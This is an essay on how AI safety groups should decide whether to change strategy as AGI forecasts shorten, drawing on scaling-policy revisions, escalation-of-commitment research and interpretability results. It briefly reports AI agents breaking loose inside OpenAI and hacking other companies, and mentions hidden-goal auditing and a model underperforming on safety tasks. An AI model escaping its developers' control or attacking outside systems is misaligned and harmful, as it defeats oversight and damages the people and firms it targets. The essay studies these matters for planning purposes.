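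They saw three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which it believed would have left it unable to do safety research at the frontier. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, but then it would have had a reason to argue that its own models added little danger, even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly, explain why and offer something in return. They preferred the last option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company would not follow in practice.

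This argument is persuasive if one accepts their premise that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. But someone who gave the old promise a 20% chance of holding lost something when Anthropic dropped it, and the new reports have to make up for that loss. GovAI's writers worry that the reports may not, because Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They would have liked more unconditional promises, such as a minimum number of safety staff or a rule that the board must approve the release of very capable models. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the reports.

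Since then Anthropic has revised the policy more often. After the first version in 2023, Anthropic took 29 months to publish three revisions and then version 3.0. It lists versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 between April 2 and May 26, 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8. The numbering suggests these were smaller changes. Karnofsky wanted frequent small revisions, though they also give outsiders more to check.

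### One researcher's confession

Individuals seem to find it easier to say that they were wrong. In April 2026, about six weeks after version 3.0, a researcher who had helped write the original proposal for scaling policies began a series of essays called *Have we already lost?* (2026). The first describes the plan for making advanced AI safe as the author understood it in mid-2024:

1. Buy time, mainly through companies' conditional promises to pause.
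2. Build AI that is strong enough to speed up research but weak enough to control.
3. Use its work to find the technical and political solutions that people could not find in time.

The third step got the least attention, and many people hoped to improvise it. The plan assumed that nobody could stop AI development soon, but that politicians and companies might accept a pause once the danger was clear. In the author's view, the field carried out much of this plan. It put people and money into Anthropic, evaluations, methods for controlling current models, and research that AI might later take over, such as interpretability.

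The author writes that many of the policy plans failed "in ways that reflect poorly on my naivete in 2024." The second essay, *Have we already lost?*, gives the details. Companies' voluntary promises seem unlikely to hold, since most of Anthropic's rivals wrote looser policies and Anthropic has now loosened its own. AI progress has been so fast that the author cannot rule out nearly full automation of coding by 2028. The most ambitious research programs have not produced major results. The author also regrets that the field has put most of its talent into one company, which is a serious problem if that company is wrong about something important.

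The third essay, *Have we already lost?*, still concludes that the answer is no. It finds that improvised methods of aligning models had worked for longer than some people expected, that the American public remained skeptical of AI, and that Anthropic had become competitive with OpenAI. An admission that leaves some hope is easier to make than one that means giving up a life's work, which may partly explain why the author made this one so readily.

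The author wrote the essays very quickly during a writing residency and needed nobody's permission. Karnofsky had to get a company to agree to new obligations, which takes far longer than changing one's mind. The individual's admission is easier partly because no budget or promise changes when a researcher posts an essay.

It also spreads the blame. A reader objected that this had been the plan of Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, not of the whole field, since others had worked to keep different plans alive. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the comments on Karnofsky's post, where one participant told Habryka that Habryka's view of scaling policies had held up better than their own, and promised to explain why. Neither seems to have lost anything by it.

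### Whether admitting error has cost groups anything

Nobody seems to have published figures on how a safety group's donations, applications or resignations changed after it admitted a mistake, so the known cases allow only rough guesses about the reputational cost.

MIRI is the clearest example of a nonprofit that said its main program had largely failed. It still received major support the following year, so the admission did not drive away every large donor. Its next fundraiser, in 2025, fell short of the target, but it came five years after the admission and after a complete change of work, so the shortfall is almost no evidence about the admission's effect. The researchers who left in 2024 did so because MIRI ended their program.

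Anthropic's staff would be the first to leave if the revision had destroyed their trust. *Have we already lost?* judged in April 2026 that the company employed most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, which rules out a mass departure in the first weeks. This is weak evidence that employees still trust the company, because many still cannot sell most of their shares, which gives them another reason to stay. Habryka, Bloom and Mowshowitz all say they trust the company's promises less, but none of them was about to give it money or work for it.

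Such figures may also miss part of the cost. *What just happened?*, a 2026 post, argues that people in the field often avoid considering alternatives to a failed approach because they want to keep their place in networks of power and money, and the security of shared beliefs. The post offers this as an impression. If it is right, the known cases understate the cost, because the groups that would suffer most from admitting a mistake never do so.

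Funders could measure at least part of this from existing records. A foundation could compare renewal rates for groups that reported dropping a plan and groups that reported finishing one, controlling for the quality scores reviewers gave their work at the time. The largest funder probably has enough grants for a rough answer. If the rates were similar, directors would have less reason to fear telling funders that they had dropped a plan. If groups that dropped plans were renewed less often, the funder would learn that its decisions had rewarded grantees for persisting.

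## When keeping the old strategy is the better choice

A funder that learned to forgive groups for dropping plans could go too far and start rewarding them for dropping good ones. A group should sometimes keep a plan that looks worse under a new forecast, because the alternative may be worse still once the group accounts for what it would lose by switching.

Consider a second group, with invented numbers that measure risk reduction in arbitrary units. Its old program is worth 10 if AGI is more than eight years away, and nothing otherwise. A new program would be worth 12 to experienced people if AGI is more than three years away. The staff lack that experience and would lose 40% of the value, which leaves 7.2. Switching would also cost 1.5 in lost output and funding. Therefore:

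staying = 10 × P(AGI more than 8 years away)

switching = 7.2 × P(AGI more than 3 years away) − 1.5

| Staff's timelines | P(more than 8 years) | P(more than 3 years) | Staying | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.8 | 0.95 | 8.0 | 5.3 |
| After they shorten | 0.4 | 0.85 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| After they lengthen again | 0.6 | 0.9 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

These formulas don't include past spending, so the answer is the same whether the group has put $1 million or $20 million into the old program.

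The chance of finishing the old program halves in the second row, yet switching is better by only 0.6. If the staff lost 46% of the new program's value instead of 40%, the two options would tie. The pivot penalty for the largest moves is bigger than that, so a group considering a very distant move could be right to stay even after its timelines shorten this much. A newcomer with the right experience and nothing to give up, such as a graduate student, should choose the new program in every row, but that advice can be wrong for an established team.

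### Switching back and forth

Suppose the group switches when its timelines shorten, and a year later they lengthen to the values in the third row. Returning to the old program would be worth 4.5 (6.0 minus another 1.5 for switching), even if the staff had forgotten nothing. Continuing the new one is worth 6.5, because the group has already switched. It should therefore keep the new program, although an identical group that never switched should keep the old one. Two groups with the same forecast and skills can be right to choose different programs, so an outsider can't conclude from the difference that either is biased.

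Waiting for more evidence can also be the better choice. Suppose the staff have just reached the second row and expect the next year's news to change their estimates to either 0.6 and 0.9 or 0.2 and 0.8, with equal probability. If they switch now, they get 4.6. If they wait and then choose the better option, they get 6.0 in the first case and 4.3 in the second, an average of 5.1. But the new program would then have to finish before an AGI that is four years away instead of three. If this lowers its chance of finishing in the second case from 0.8 to 0.65, the gain from waiting disappears. A delay of a few months is therefore easier to justify than a delay of a year.

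Forecasters reversed themselves twice between 2024 and 2026, so a group that followed every swing would have gone through the disruption of changing strategy several times. This is a good reason not to react to small changes in forecasts, but a poor reason to ignore the large shift of 2026, because the same reasoning would have supported keeping the old plan at every date since 2024.

### Comparative advantage

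The 40% loss in the example measures how much better the staff are at their own subject than at the new one. The choice also depends on what other people could do. Suppose a team of industry engineers would produce 2 from the old program and 9 from the new, if each finished in time. If the field needs one team on each program, the specialists should stay and the engineers should take the new work, because both teams would produce less if they swapped.

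Comparative advantage shows who should do which job, but it assumes that both jobs are worth doing. With the shortened timelines, the specialists add 4.0 by staying, or 4.6 by joining the engineers if the new program has room for two teams. Staying becomes the better choice if the second team would mostly repeat the first team's work. A director who relies on comparative advantage therefore needs to know how much useful work the new program has for a second team.

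Comparative advantage can equally support a change, as it did for the interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

### Covering longer timelines for the whole field

AGI may be further away than most safety researchers expect, and someone in the field should be ready for that. A group can therefore keep a long-term program even if its own staff expect AGI sooner.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, compares how much difference people can make if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each date is. It estimates that if people avert an AI takeover, the future will be 30 to 50% more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because very fast change makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the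 2035 case would therefore do as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers meet this condition if they can start immediately. Staff who need two years of retraining probably don't, so the note's reasoning could justify one group changing strategy quickly and another keeping its old one. The note also suggests that funders have more leverage if AGI comes later, since they would have time to spend large sums well.

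Some work for longer timelines has to start now. Forethought's examples include outreach to students, support for politicians early in their careers, and building an AI safety community in China. Other work can wait until the field is larger. The effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25% a year, and at that rate it would have two to six times its 2027 resources by 2035. There is little reason to assign scarce people today to a program that a larger field could easily begin in 2030.

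The main trouble with the portfolio argument is that every established group can use it. Imagine a field of 100 groups that puts a 30% chance on AGI being more than eight years away. If each extra group adds value in inverse proportion to the number already doing the same work, the best split follows the probabilities, and 30 groups should prepare for the longer timeline. If success on that timeline is worth 30 to 50% more, the number rises to between 36 and 39. If 70 groups still run eight-year programs because each says somebody has to, about 30 of them are mistaken. The argument gives no way to tell which ones, so a group also needs a reason why it should be among those that stay.

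### Work that AI may finish

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Nesov, April 2025) gives a reason to continue long-horizon research that doesn't depend on long timelines. AI systems may soon do alignment research themselves, and people will have to tell them what to work on. Even a very incomplete theory gives the systems something definite to continue. Without one, people would have to rely on the AI's own judgment about which problems matter. Nesov was thinking of subjects such as agent foundations and decision theory, which may be decades from practical use at human speed.

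The size of this benefit matters. One commenter who disagreed with Nesov guessed that short timelines cut the usefulness of such research by a factor of ten. In the worked example, an unfinished old program would then be worth 1 instead of nothing, and staying would be worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6, the same as switching. Even on a skeptic's estimate, the prospect of handing work to AI can decide a close case, but it would not justify staying with a program that was far behind.

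Commenters on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* also disagree about whether anyone would continue the research. One expected AI companies to direct their research agents only toward ideas that their leaders respect, and concluded that long-term researchers should work harder to become credible. Another answered that several companies sell access to nearly their best models, which outsiders can direct themselves. This assumes that the companies will keep selling access, and a skeptic thought they might stop once a model became extremely useful for cyberwarfare. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) says that by March 2026 Anthropic had found nation-state-level hacking ability in its model Mythos.

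The AI might also do the work badly. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #194* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. Several commenters on Nesov's post doubted that anyone could trust a misaligned AI with alignment research, and one called the argument "just cope".

Even groups that accept Nesov's argument should change some of their work. Large software projects should wait, because engineering gets faster as AI improves. Suppose a tool takes two years to build now but would take eight months with next year's AI. Starting a year later would finish it four months sooner. Meanwhile, staff could work out how to check an AI's answers, which would make their research agenda easier to hand over. They could also collect data that takes years to accumulate, such as a record of how well AI companies keep their promises. One commenter gave the example of research on aging,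 where a future AI could use measurements that take decades to collect.

David Manheim agreed with Nesov and added that superintelligence could still be a long way off even if AGI comes early, and that aligning AGI doesn't necessarily solve the risks of superintelligence. On that view, the old program would keep some value after AGI arrives. A group relying on this possibility should forecast superintelligence separately, because a median date for AGI doesn't give a date for superintelligence.

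### Research whose use nobody can foresee

After the Google DeepMind team announced its new direction, one researcher objected to asking scientists for a theory of change in advance. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how people would use their theories, and they would have done worse science if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. A field that picks every project for its expected effect may never seek the kind of understanding that would solve the problem.

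This is a real cost of planning around short timelines, but the argument is a weak defense of any one program because it applies equally to every program whose use no one can explain, including useless ones. The benefits of the great discoveries also often took generations to arrive, and a group with a four-year forecast does not expect to have that long. Other researchers replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, which could greatly reduce the risk without eliminating it. One also pointed out that curiosity about intelligence had driven much of the AI research that created the danger. The Google DeepMind team allows curiosity-driven projects as long as researchers keep checking them against practical tasks.

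The objection is strongest for the field as a whole. It justifies choosing some people for their ability, keeping them on fundamental questions, and letting them follow their own judgment. A group that wants to do this work should say so openly and not promise its donors a finished method by a certain date.

### A call to rethink, checked two years later

In January 2025 an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, "The game board has been flipped", urged people who worked on AI safety to reconsider what they were doing. Its author cited shorter timelines, Donald Trump's return to the presidency, OpenAI's o1, a cheap rival model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and huge spending on data centers. The author also expected companies to use their best models internally for longer before releasing them. Even a 30% chance of AGI within four years could be enough, in the author's view, to make work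 for that case a top priority. The main recommendations were to:

- communicate with the public and with conservative leaders, and build a mass movement
- take jobs at leading AI companies
- work with the Trump administration and write policies that suit it
- find ways to stop people from using AI to seize power
- use AI tools for safety and governance work
- make risky investments in AI that would pay off under short timelines

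The advice on communication has held up best. Yudkowsky and Soares's book drew praise from both Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, and Congressman Brad Sherman held a copy in the chambers of Congress. But much of this success was due to events. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and hacked other companies in July. The essay considered such warnings somewhat less likely because the most advanced models might never be released, but these agents did their damage without an official release. Its prediction that outsiders would know less was more accurate. OpenAI did not give even a partial account until the end of July, and a METR investigation in August showed that the incidents had been much worse than OpenAI disclosed.

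The advice to join an AI company has a more mixed record. One reader replied to the essay that the previous year's evidence weighed against joining, because open models, which anyone can download, had come closer to the best private ones, and researchers at the companies were mostly in a worse position to do research than those outside. The essay's author answered that insiders would matter most around the arrival of AGI, when companies would shut outsiders out, and that thirty concerned people inside would be far better than ten.

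Later events support the reply as far as research is concerned. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI had restricted what their staff could publish since about 2022. In the fall of 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and participants in Anthropic's own fellowship program did prominent work on open models. Some work still needs access to private models, as the testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

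Insiders have had more effect on public debate, though partly by leaving. Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives." Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, recounts that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic then publicly put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. Days later, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies and governments to cooperate in pacing frontier AI development. This sequence doesn't prove that Coxon changed Amodei's mind, but Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, credits the resignation with putting AI safety in the spotlight. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, thinks that closeness to the companies has done harm and wants other people to take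 the lead.

There is less evidence about the other recommendations. Working with the administration had not won it over by September 2026, when the *Guardian* reported that Vice President JD Vance had dismissed AI regulation, but nobody knows what would have happened without the attempt. Forethought disagrees with the essay about when to work on preventing seizures of power. It classes this work as improving a future in which people have already avoided an AI takeover, and thinks such work probably has the most leverage if AGI is more than ten years away. Investing produced very large paper gains for those who held Anthropic shares.

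A group would have done well to review its plans in January 2025 because of this essay, but adopting all of its suggestions would have meant at least one major move, into company jobs, for reasons that looked weaker within a year. The essay called its suggestions speculative and said many would probably change. A call to reconsider can be right even if its suggestions are unreliable, and keeping the old strategy after a serious review is one way to respond to it.

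### The neurons that researchers gave up on

Interpretability researchers may have abandoned one approach too soon. Early on, they tried to understand neural networks one neuron at a time. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers attributed this to overlapping concepts and turned to sparse autoencoders to separate them.

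In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata had helped to produce it and had long been pessimistic about detailed understanding. When Cammarata retrained the image model with ordinary improvements to its design, the share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100%. Many apparently mixed neurons turned out to have grown from one idea. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

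Cammarata also estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activity and one for negative. In 2023, an earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The 90% figure depends on where one draws the line between one job and two, and Cammarata calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

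In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in part of another Qwen model and found that its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write short descriptions of what neurons do. Given a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons mix unrelated meanings.

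In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic studied what each neuron adds to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron, for example, adds the name "John" in two contexts that seem unrelated, a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represented related ideas.

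These findings weaken the case against full reverse-engineering. The Google DeepMind team had played down that goal ten months earlier, partly because concepts seemed to overlap. But knowing what each neuron does is still far from knowing how a network reaches a decision. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch.

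Scale may also be a problem. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% across the Gemma 3 family. But the number of neurons needed for each piece of text was about twenty times higher in the largest Gemma 3 model than in the smallest. A person tracing one answer would have more to follow as models grow, even if each neuron were perfectly clear. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results apply to those companies' unpublished designs, but thinks some of them probably do.

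*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports useful but modest practical results. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods, and they helped auditors find hidden behaviors in models that had gone through extra training. That last use is close to the first invented institute's goal.

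A team that had persisted in improving sparse autoencoders would have gained little, since Cammarata argues that networks may not need untangling. The approach that now looks better is studying neurons, which the field had left years before. A few researchers kept at it throughout, and Tigges and colleagues build on their work. This supports keeping some people on unpopular approaches, but nobody in 2023 could have confidently picked the right ones, and the new results don't make the Google DeepMind team's 2025 decision a bad one given the evidence it had.

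Such findings could, however, change what a group should do next. Suppose the finding shortens the old program in the worked example from eight years to five, and the staff think there is a 65% chance that AGI is more than five years away. Staying would then be worth 6.5, compared with 4.6 for switching. For a group that had already switched, going back would be worth 5.0 and carrying on 6.1, so it should not return.

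### Questions for a group that wants to stay

A biased group can use any of these arguments. The commenter who valued Nesov's unfinished research at a tenth also suspected that people invested in theoretical work were looking for reasons to continue it. That suspicion doesn't refute the argument, but a group can check itself by asking:

1. **What evidence would make us switch?** In the worked example, the staff should switch when the chance of AGI being more than eight years away falls below about 46%, if the chance of its being more than three years away stays at 85%. A real group can't be so precise, but if no forecast or result would move it, its forecast plays no part in the decision.
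2. **Did we hold this reason before our timelines changed?** A reason that first appeared after the bad news isn't necessarily wrong, but it deserves a harder look.
3. **Who has estimated the value of the alternative?** If only the old program's staff have done so, they have probably used their own doubts about the new work and someone else's optimism about nothing.
4. **Would we accept this reason from another group?** If every group that covers long timelines would give the same answer, it doesn't explain why this one should.
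5. **What have we changed because of it?** Staff who expect AI to finish their research should be writing it up so that a stranger could continue it, and putting off the heavy engineering. Staff who are covering long timelines for the field should be telling donors that, by their own median forecast, the work will probably come too late.

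## Ways to make a change of strategy easier

A group can ask itself all five questions and still get the wrong answers, because the people answering began the program, know how to run it and live on a grant that pays for it. It helps more to change who answers, or to make it easier to answer honestly. Each remedy addresses a particular cause of inertia, so a group that is stuck because of its grant will gain little from a new reviewer. Almost all the evidence comes from outside AI safety, mostly from experiments on students and managers. The evidence from AI safety consists of only a few cases, with nothing to compare them to.

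### A reviewer who never liked the program

If people escalate their commitment to a project to justify their own choices, someone else should decide whether to continue. Staw and Ross recommended this, but Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) found only conditional support for it when they tested it in a working organization instead of a laboratory. Californian banks recorded more bad loans after their executives left, which is also some evidence for the advice. However, attempts to repeat Staw's original experiment have had mixed results.

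A likely reason is that responsibility matters mainly through its effect on what people believe. In *Preference-based escalation*, Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009) found that people who had chosen a course of action liked it more, and that responsibility had no effect beyond this. Participants who had not chosen the plan but favored it reinvested about as much as those who had chosen it. In *Stuck in the Past*, Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006) asked managers whether to launch a product and later, after disappointing sales, whether to continue. Managers didn't need to have been involved in the launch to persist with it. They persisted mainly because they gave too much weight to their early optimism when the bad news came in.

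A new reviewer who absorbs the original proposal's optimism can therefore fail in the same way as its author. For the invented institute, this rules out the board members who approved the program and an interpretability researcher elsewhere who has believed in the approach for years. It may help if the reviewer estimates current timelines and the value of the alternatives before reading the proposal, though nobody seems to have tested whether this order makes a difference. The reviewer's own history also matters. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that an earlier mistake affected how far people later escalated their commitment, and that the effect depended on whether they had persisted with a failing project or abandoned a promising one.

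People who never favored a program usually know the least about it, and only a specialist can tell whether a late tool will ever work. The institute could ask its own researchers to estimate what they can finish and by when, ask people who already test released models to estimate what the same money would achieve in testing, and have someone with no stake in either compare the two estimates. The testers will probably overrate their own subject, but each option would at least have an advocate.

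### Deciding in advance when to stop

Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992) ran the first experiment to compare techniques for reducing escalation of commitment, testing six of them. Participants made an investment, learned that it was going badly and decided how much more to put in. Before the second decision, different groups received different instructions. *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment* (Pala, Vriens and Vennix) summarizes the techniques and their results.

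| Technique | Effect on further spending |
|---|---|
| List the advantages and disadvantages of every option | No reduction |
| Set minimum targets that will lead to a change of policy if missed | Reduced it |
| Ease people's worries about justifying themselves | Reduced it |
| Tell people that their decisions show how able they are | No reduction |
| Tell people that others will judge how they decide | Reduced it |
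| Tell people that others will judge how the first investment turns out | Tended to increase it |

The first row is a concern for anyone planning a strategy retreat, because the main result of a retreat is often a careful list of pros and cons.

Further support for the second row comes from Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), who tested five procedures on decisions about failing new products. According to Pala and colleagues, better information did not reduce escalation, because managers distorted it to fit what they had already decided. The two most effective procedures relied less on information. One gave the second decision to someone else, and the other committed managers to a stopping rule fixed beforehand. Letting managers write their own stopping rule was less effective. But Simonson and Staw's participants set their own targets and still spent less, so the evidence on who should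 write the rule conflicts. It is safer for the board or a funder to set it.

Pala and colleagues are more optimistic that information can help. Their students played board members who had backed a strategy for a struggling supermarket chain. The students wrote down why the strategy was good, heard that it was failing and then chose how much more to invest, up to €1 million. Those given no help invested €624,000 on average, those given a list of important factors €489,000, and those given a diagram of how the factors affected one another €433,000. Only the difference between the diagram group and the group with no help was statistically significant at the usual standard. All three groups had planned to invest about €750,000 to €775,000 before the bad news, so even the students without help cut back.

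The evidence for judging people by how they decide has weakened. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one failed attempt, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, to repeat Simonson and Staw's findings on accountability. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could and found no effect. They then ran a second experiment with a stronger instruction and more participants, and again found none.

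In *Process Accountability as a De-Escalation Technique*, Moser, Wolff and Soucek suggest why the effect might be hard to detect. Their 76 students managed a disappointing trainee through eight stages of a 22-month program and could keep, transfer or dismiss the trainee at each one. Students who expected to explain their reasoning to a committee of experts were readier to give up on the trainee, but mainly at the later stages. This is apparently because people who must justify a decision first want more information, which they can get only by continuing. The instruction's effect on how fairly they searched for information faded over time. With samples this small, the pattern may not hold. If it does, the remedy works slowly, which is a drawback for a group with four years left.

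There is a case for rewarding sound decisions over good outcomes, because a safety group may never learn whether its work prevented anything. Biyalogorsky and colleagues describe a former Kodak chief executive who counted a product team as a success when it rightly stopped investing in an idea, and who called the project "the world's fastest failure." A funder could do the same for a grantee that closes a program early and explains why.

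Any of these methods can also end good programs. A research project funded by the DFG, Germany's main research funder, set out to reexamine them partly for this reason, since people sometimes give up too readily even without encouragement. Suppose 30 of 100 programs are failing, and a target stops 80% of those programs and 20% of the sound ones. The target would stop 24 failing programs and 14 sound ones, so more than a third of the closures would be mistakes. An appeal to an outside reviewer would help. If the reviewer saved half of these sound programs and a quarter of the failing ones, 25 programs would close, 7 of them sound. But the appeal brings back some of the discretion that made escalation possible, so a program that misses its target should stop unless its staff persuade the reviewer to let it continue.

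Besides targets for research progress, the institute needs a target for the forecast itself, such as the chance of finishing before AGI. If timelines shorten, it could meet every research target and still finish three years too late. Forecasts of AGI are extremely ambiguous, and without a standard, people can read ambiguous news however they like. In a 1999 laboratory experiment on marketing a software product, participants whose early feedback had been ambiguous kept raising their spending after the news turned bad, while those with clear feedback did not. Having a standard to judge by reduced the effect.

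### Buying skill and testing a move cheaply

A group can avoid much of the pivot penalty by hiring people who already have the skill, as MIRI did for communications and governance. It can also choose the useful work closest to its staff's existing skills. For example, the institute's researchers would lose less by testing what happens inside released models than by testing only what the models write.

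The group may not be able to afford new hires. At $150,000 a person, the institute's general support pays for three people, all already on staff, so without a new grant it can hire a tester only by dismissing a researcher or spending its reserve. New hires may also have little influence, since the seven or eight people who joined for the old program will still outnumber them. MIRI avoided this problem by letting a whole team go, but that is a harsh remedy, and MIRI is only one case.

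Time-boxing a project, as the Google DeepMind team does, limits how much a group risks on work it may not be good at. Based on the pivot penalty, the institute's testing would be worth an estimated 0.38V if the staff adapt well and 0.25V if they adapt badly, compared with 0.30V for staying. If the two cases are equally likely, switching immediately is worth 0.315V on average. Two researchers could instead try the work for two months, at a cost of $50,000. If the trial showed which case was true, the institute could switch only if the staff adapt well. It would then get 0.38V or 0.30V, an average of 0.34V, or about 0.33V after allowing for the delay.

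A real trial would show less than that, because the first work after a move is probably the worst, and a poor result after two months might only mean that the researchers were still learning. Someone other than the people doing the trial also needs to enforce the limit, or two months can become six.

### A separate unit or a new organization

Clark Gilbert's 2005 study of newspapers going online is the best-known evidence for moving new work out of the old organization. Gilbert distinguished resource rigidity, a failure to change where the money goes, from routine rigidity, a failure to change how people use it. Newspapers that saw the internet as a grave threat overcame resource rigidity by spending heavily, but their routine rigidity got worse. Their managers centralized decisions, experimented less and largely reproduced the printed paper on a screen. Newspapers did better when they brought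 outsiders into the decision and gave the online business its own unit, where people could see the web as an opportunity.

Gilbert compared a small number of organizations, and the newspapers that set up separate units may have been better run to begin with. ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary* describes a later study by researchers who considered Gilbert's work influential but limited. They replicated it and extended it to other settings. If the pattern carries over to safety groups, alarm about short timelines could help them raise and spend more money but also make them stick more rigidly to familiar methods.

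A separate unit also limits the disruption that Hannan and colleagues describe, because a change in one place forces fewer changes elsewhere. Staff don't have to agree on what kind of organization they work for, either.

The clearest case in AI safety is METR. It began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on alignment. In September 2023 the team published its description of responsible scaling policies, and on December 4 it announced that its incubation was ending and it would become an independent nonprofit. By then it had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to PulseAugur's *ARC Evals is now METR*, so it started with a track record. Three years later, forecasters rely on METR's measurements, and it has investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents. ARC continued its theoretical work.

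METR shows that a group can develop new work internally and then spin it out. It doesn't show that a spin-out helps a group to give something up, because ARC never had to. ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on superintelligence, is a looser example. Andrea Miotti, who had worked on policy at the AI company Conjecture, started it in 2023. Its campaign would have been awkward to run from inside an AI company. By the end of 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI.

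New organizations are fragile, and the Center for AI Policy lasted only about two years. A spin-out can also make the old organization more rigid. If the three researchers at the institute who most doubt its program left to test models and took the general support with them, the remaining seven would be its strongest believers, funded entirely by money restricted to that program. They could go on as before and point to the new group as proof that someone was covering short timelines. A spin-out therefore shouldn't replace a review of the old program.

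### Grants that let a group change its mind

The cheapest remedy for donor lock-in is to lift the restriction. Switching all ten of the institute's staff now would take $1.05 million from its reserve. The foundation could cover this with a transition grant, which pays a group's costs while it changes strategy, but that would cost another $1.05 million. Letting the institute redirect its existing grant would have the same effect at no extra cost to the foundation.

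Asking a funder to approve a change of strategy exposes the group's doubts, so grant terms should allow smaller changes without permission. An agreement could let a grantee move up to 30% of the restricted money to other AI safety work after telling the funder. For the institute, that is $315,000 a year, enough to pay for two more people, so half of the staff could switch without drawing on the reserve. The funder could still veto larger changes.

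Evidence from biomedical research suggests that the freedom to change course is useful. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds scientists for several years at a time, encourages them to change direction, tolerates early failures and phases out its money if it doesn't renew. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared these scientists with similarly accomplished ones on ordinary NIH grants. The Hughes scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and explored more new subjects, though they also had more flops. The comparison may not have fully allowed for their unusual talent, and most of them stayed within biology.

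The Survival and Flourishing Fund has described most of the grants it recommends as general support. No AI safety funder seems to advertise a transition grant for organizations, although a program officer may well arrange one privately. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supported many individuals while they moved into safety work, is closing.

An exit grant is a final payment that gives a group time to find other donors or close properly. Coefficient Giving made a large one in 2021, when it moved its criminal justice program into a new organization, Just Impact, and gave it $50 million to start. Exit grants could make it easier for a funder to end an AI safety program that no longer fits its forecast, because the program officer would not have to abandon people who had trusted the foundation.

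Flexible money can also help a group avoid change. A group may use general support to continue exactly what a restricted grant would have required, or spend an exit grant on a year of fundraising for the old program. Funders who loosen their terms should therefore ask for a review at a fixed date, and say beforehand that they will not penalize a grantee at renewal for reporting that it dropped a plan. That promise resembles Simonson and Staw's third technique, which worked in their experiment, though Barton and colleagues found no benefit from a similar idea in a real organization. Grantees will believe the promise only after they have seen another grantee drop a plan and get renewed.

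### Dated statements of assumptions

A leader who wrote down in advance what would change the strategy can later present the change as keeping to the plan. This should reduce the reputational cost, particularly if the statement gives pragmatic reasons, since audiences judge people who abandon moral positions more harshly. At the start of its program, in January 2025, the institute could have published something like this:

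- We put a 15% chance on AGI arriving before the program ends in December 2032.
- We will revise that figure every six months.
- If it reaches 40% at two reviews in a row, or 60% at any one, a reviewer who did not choose the program will compare it with the best alternative.
- If our tools cannot find a planted goal in a small model by the end of 2027, we will stop unless the reviewer persuades the board otherwise.

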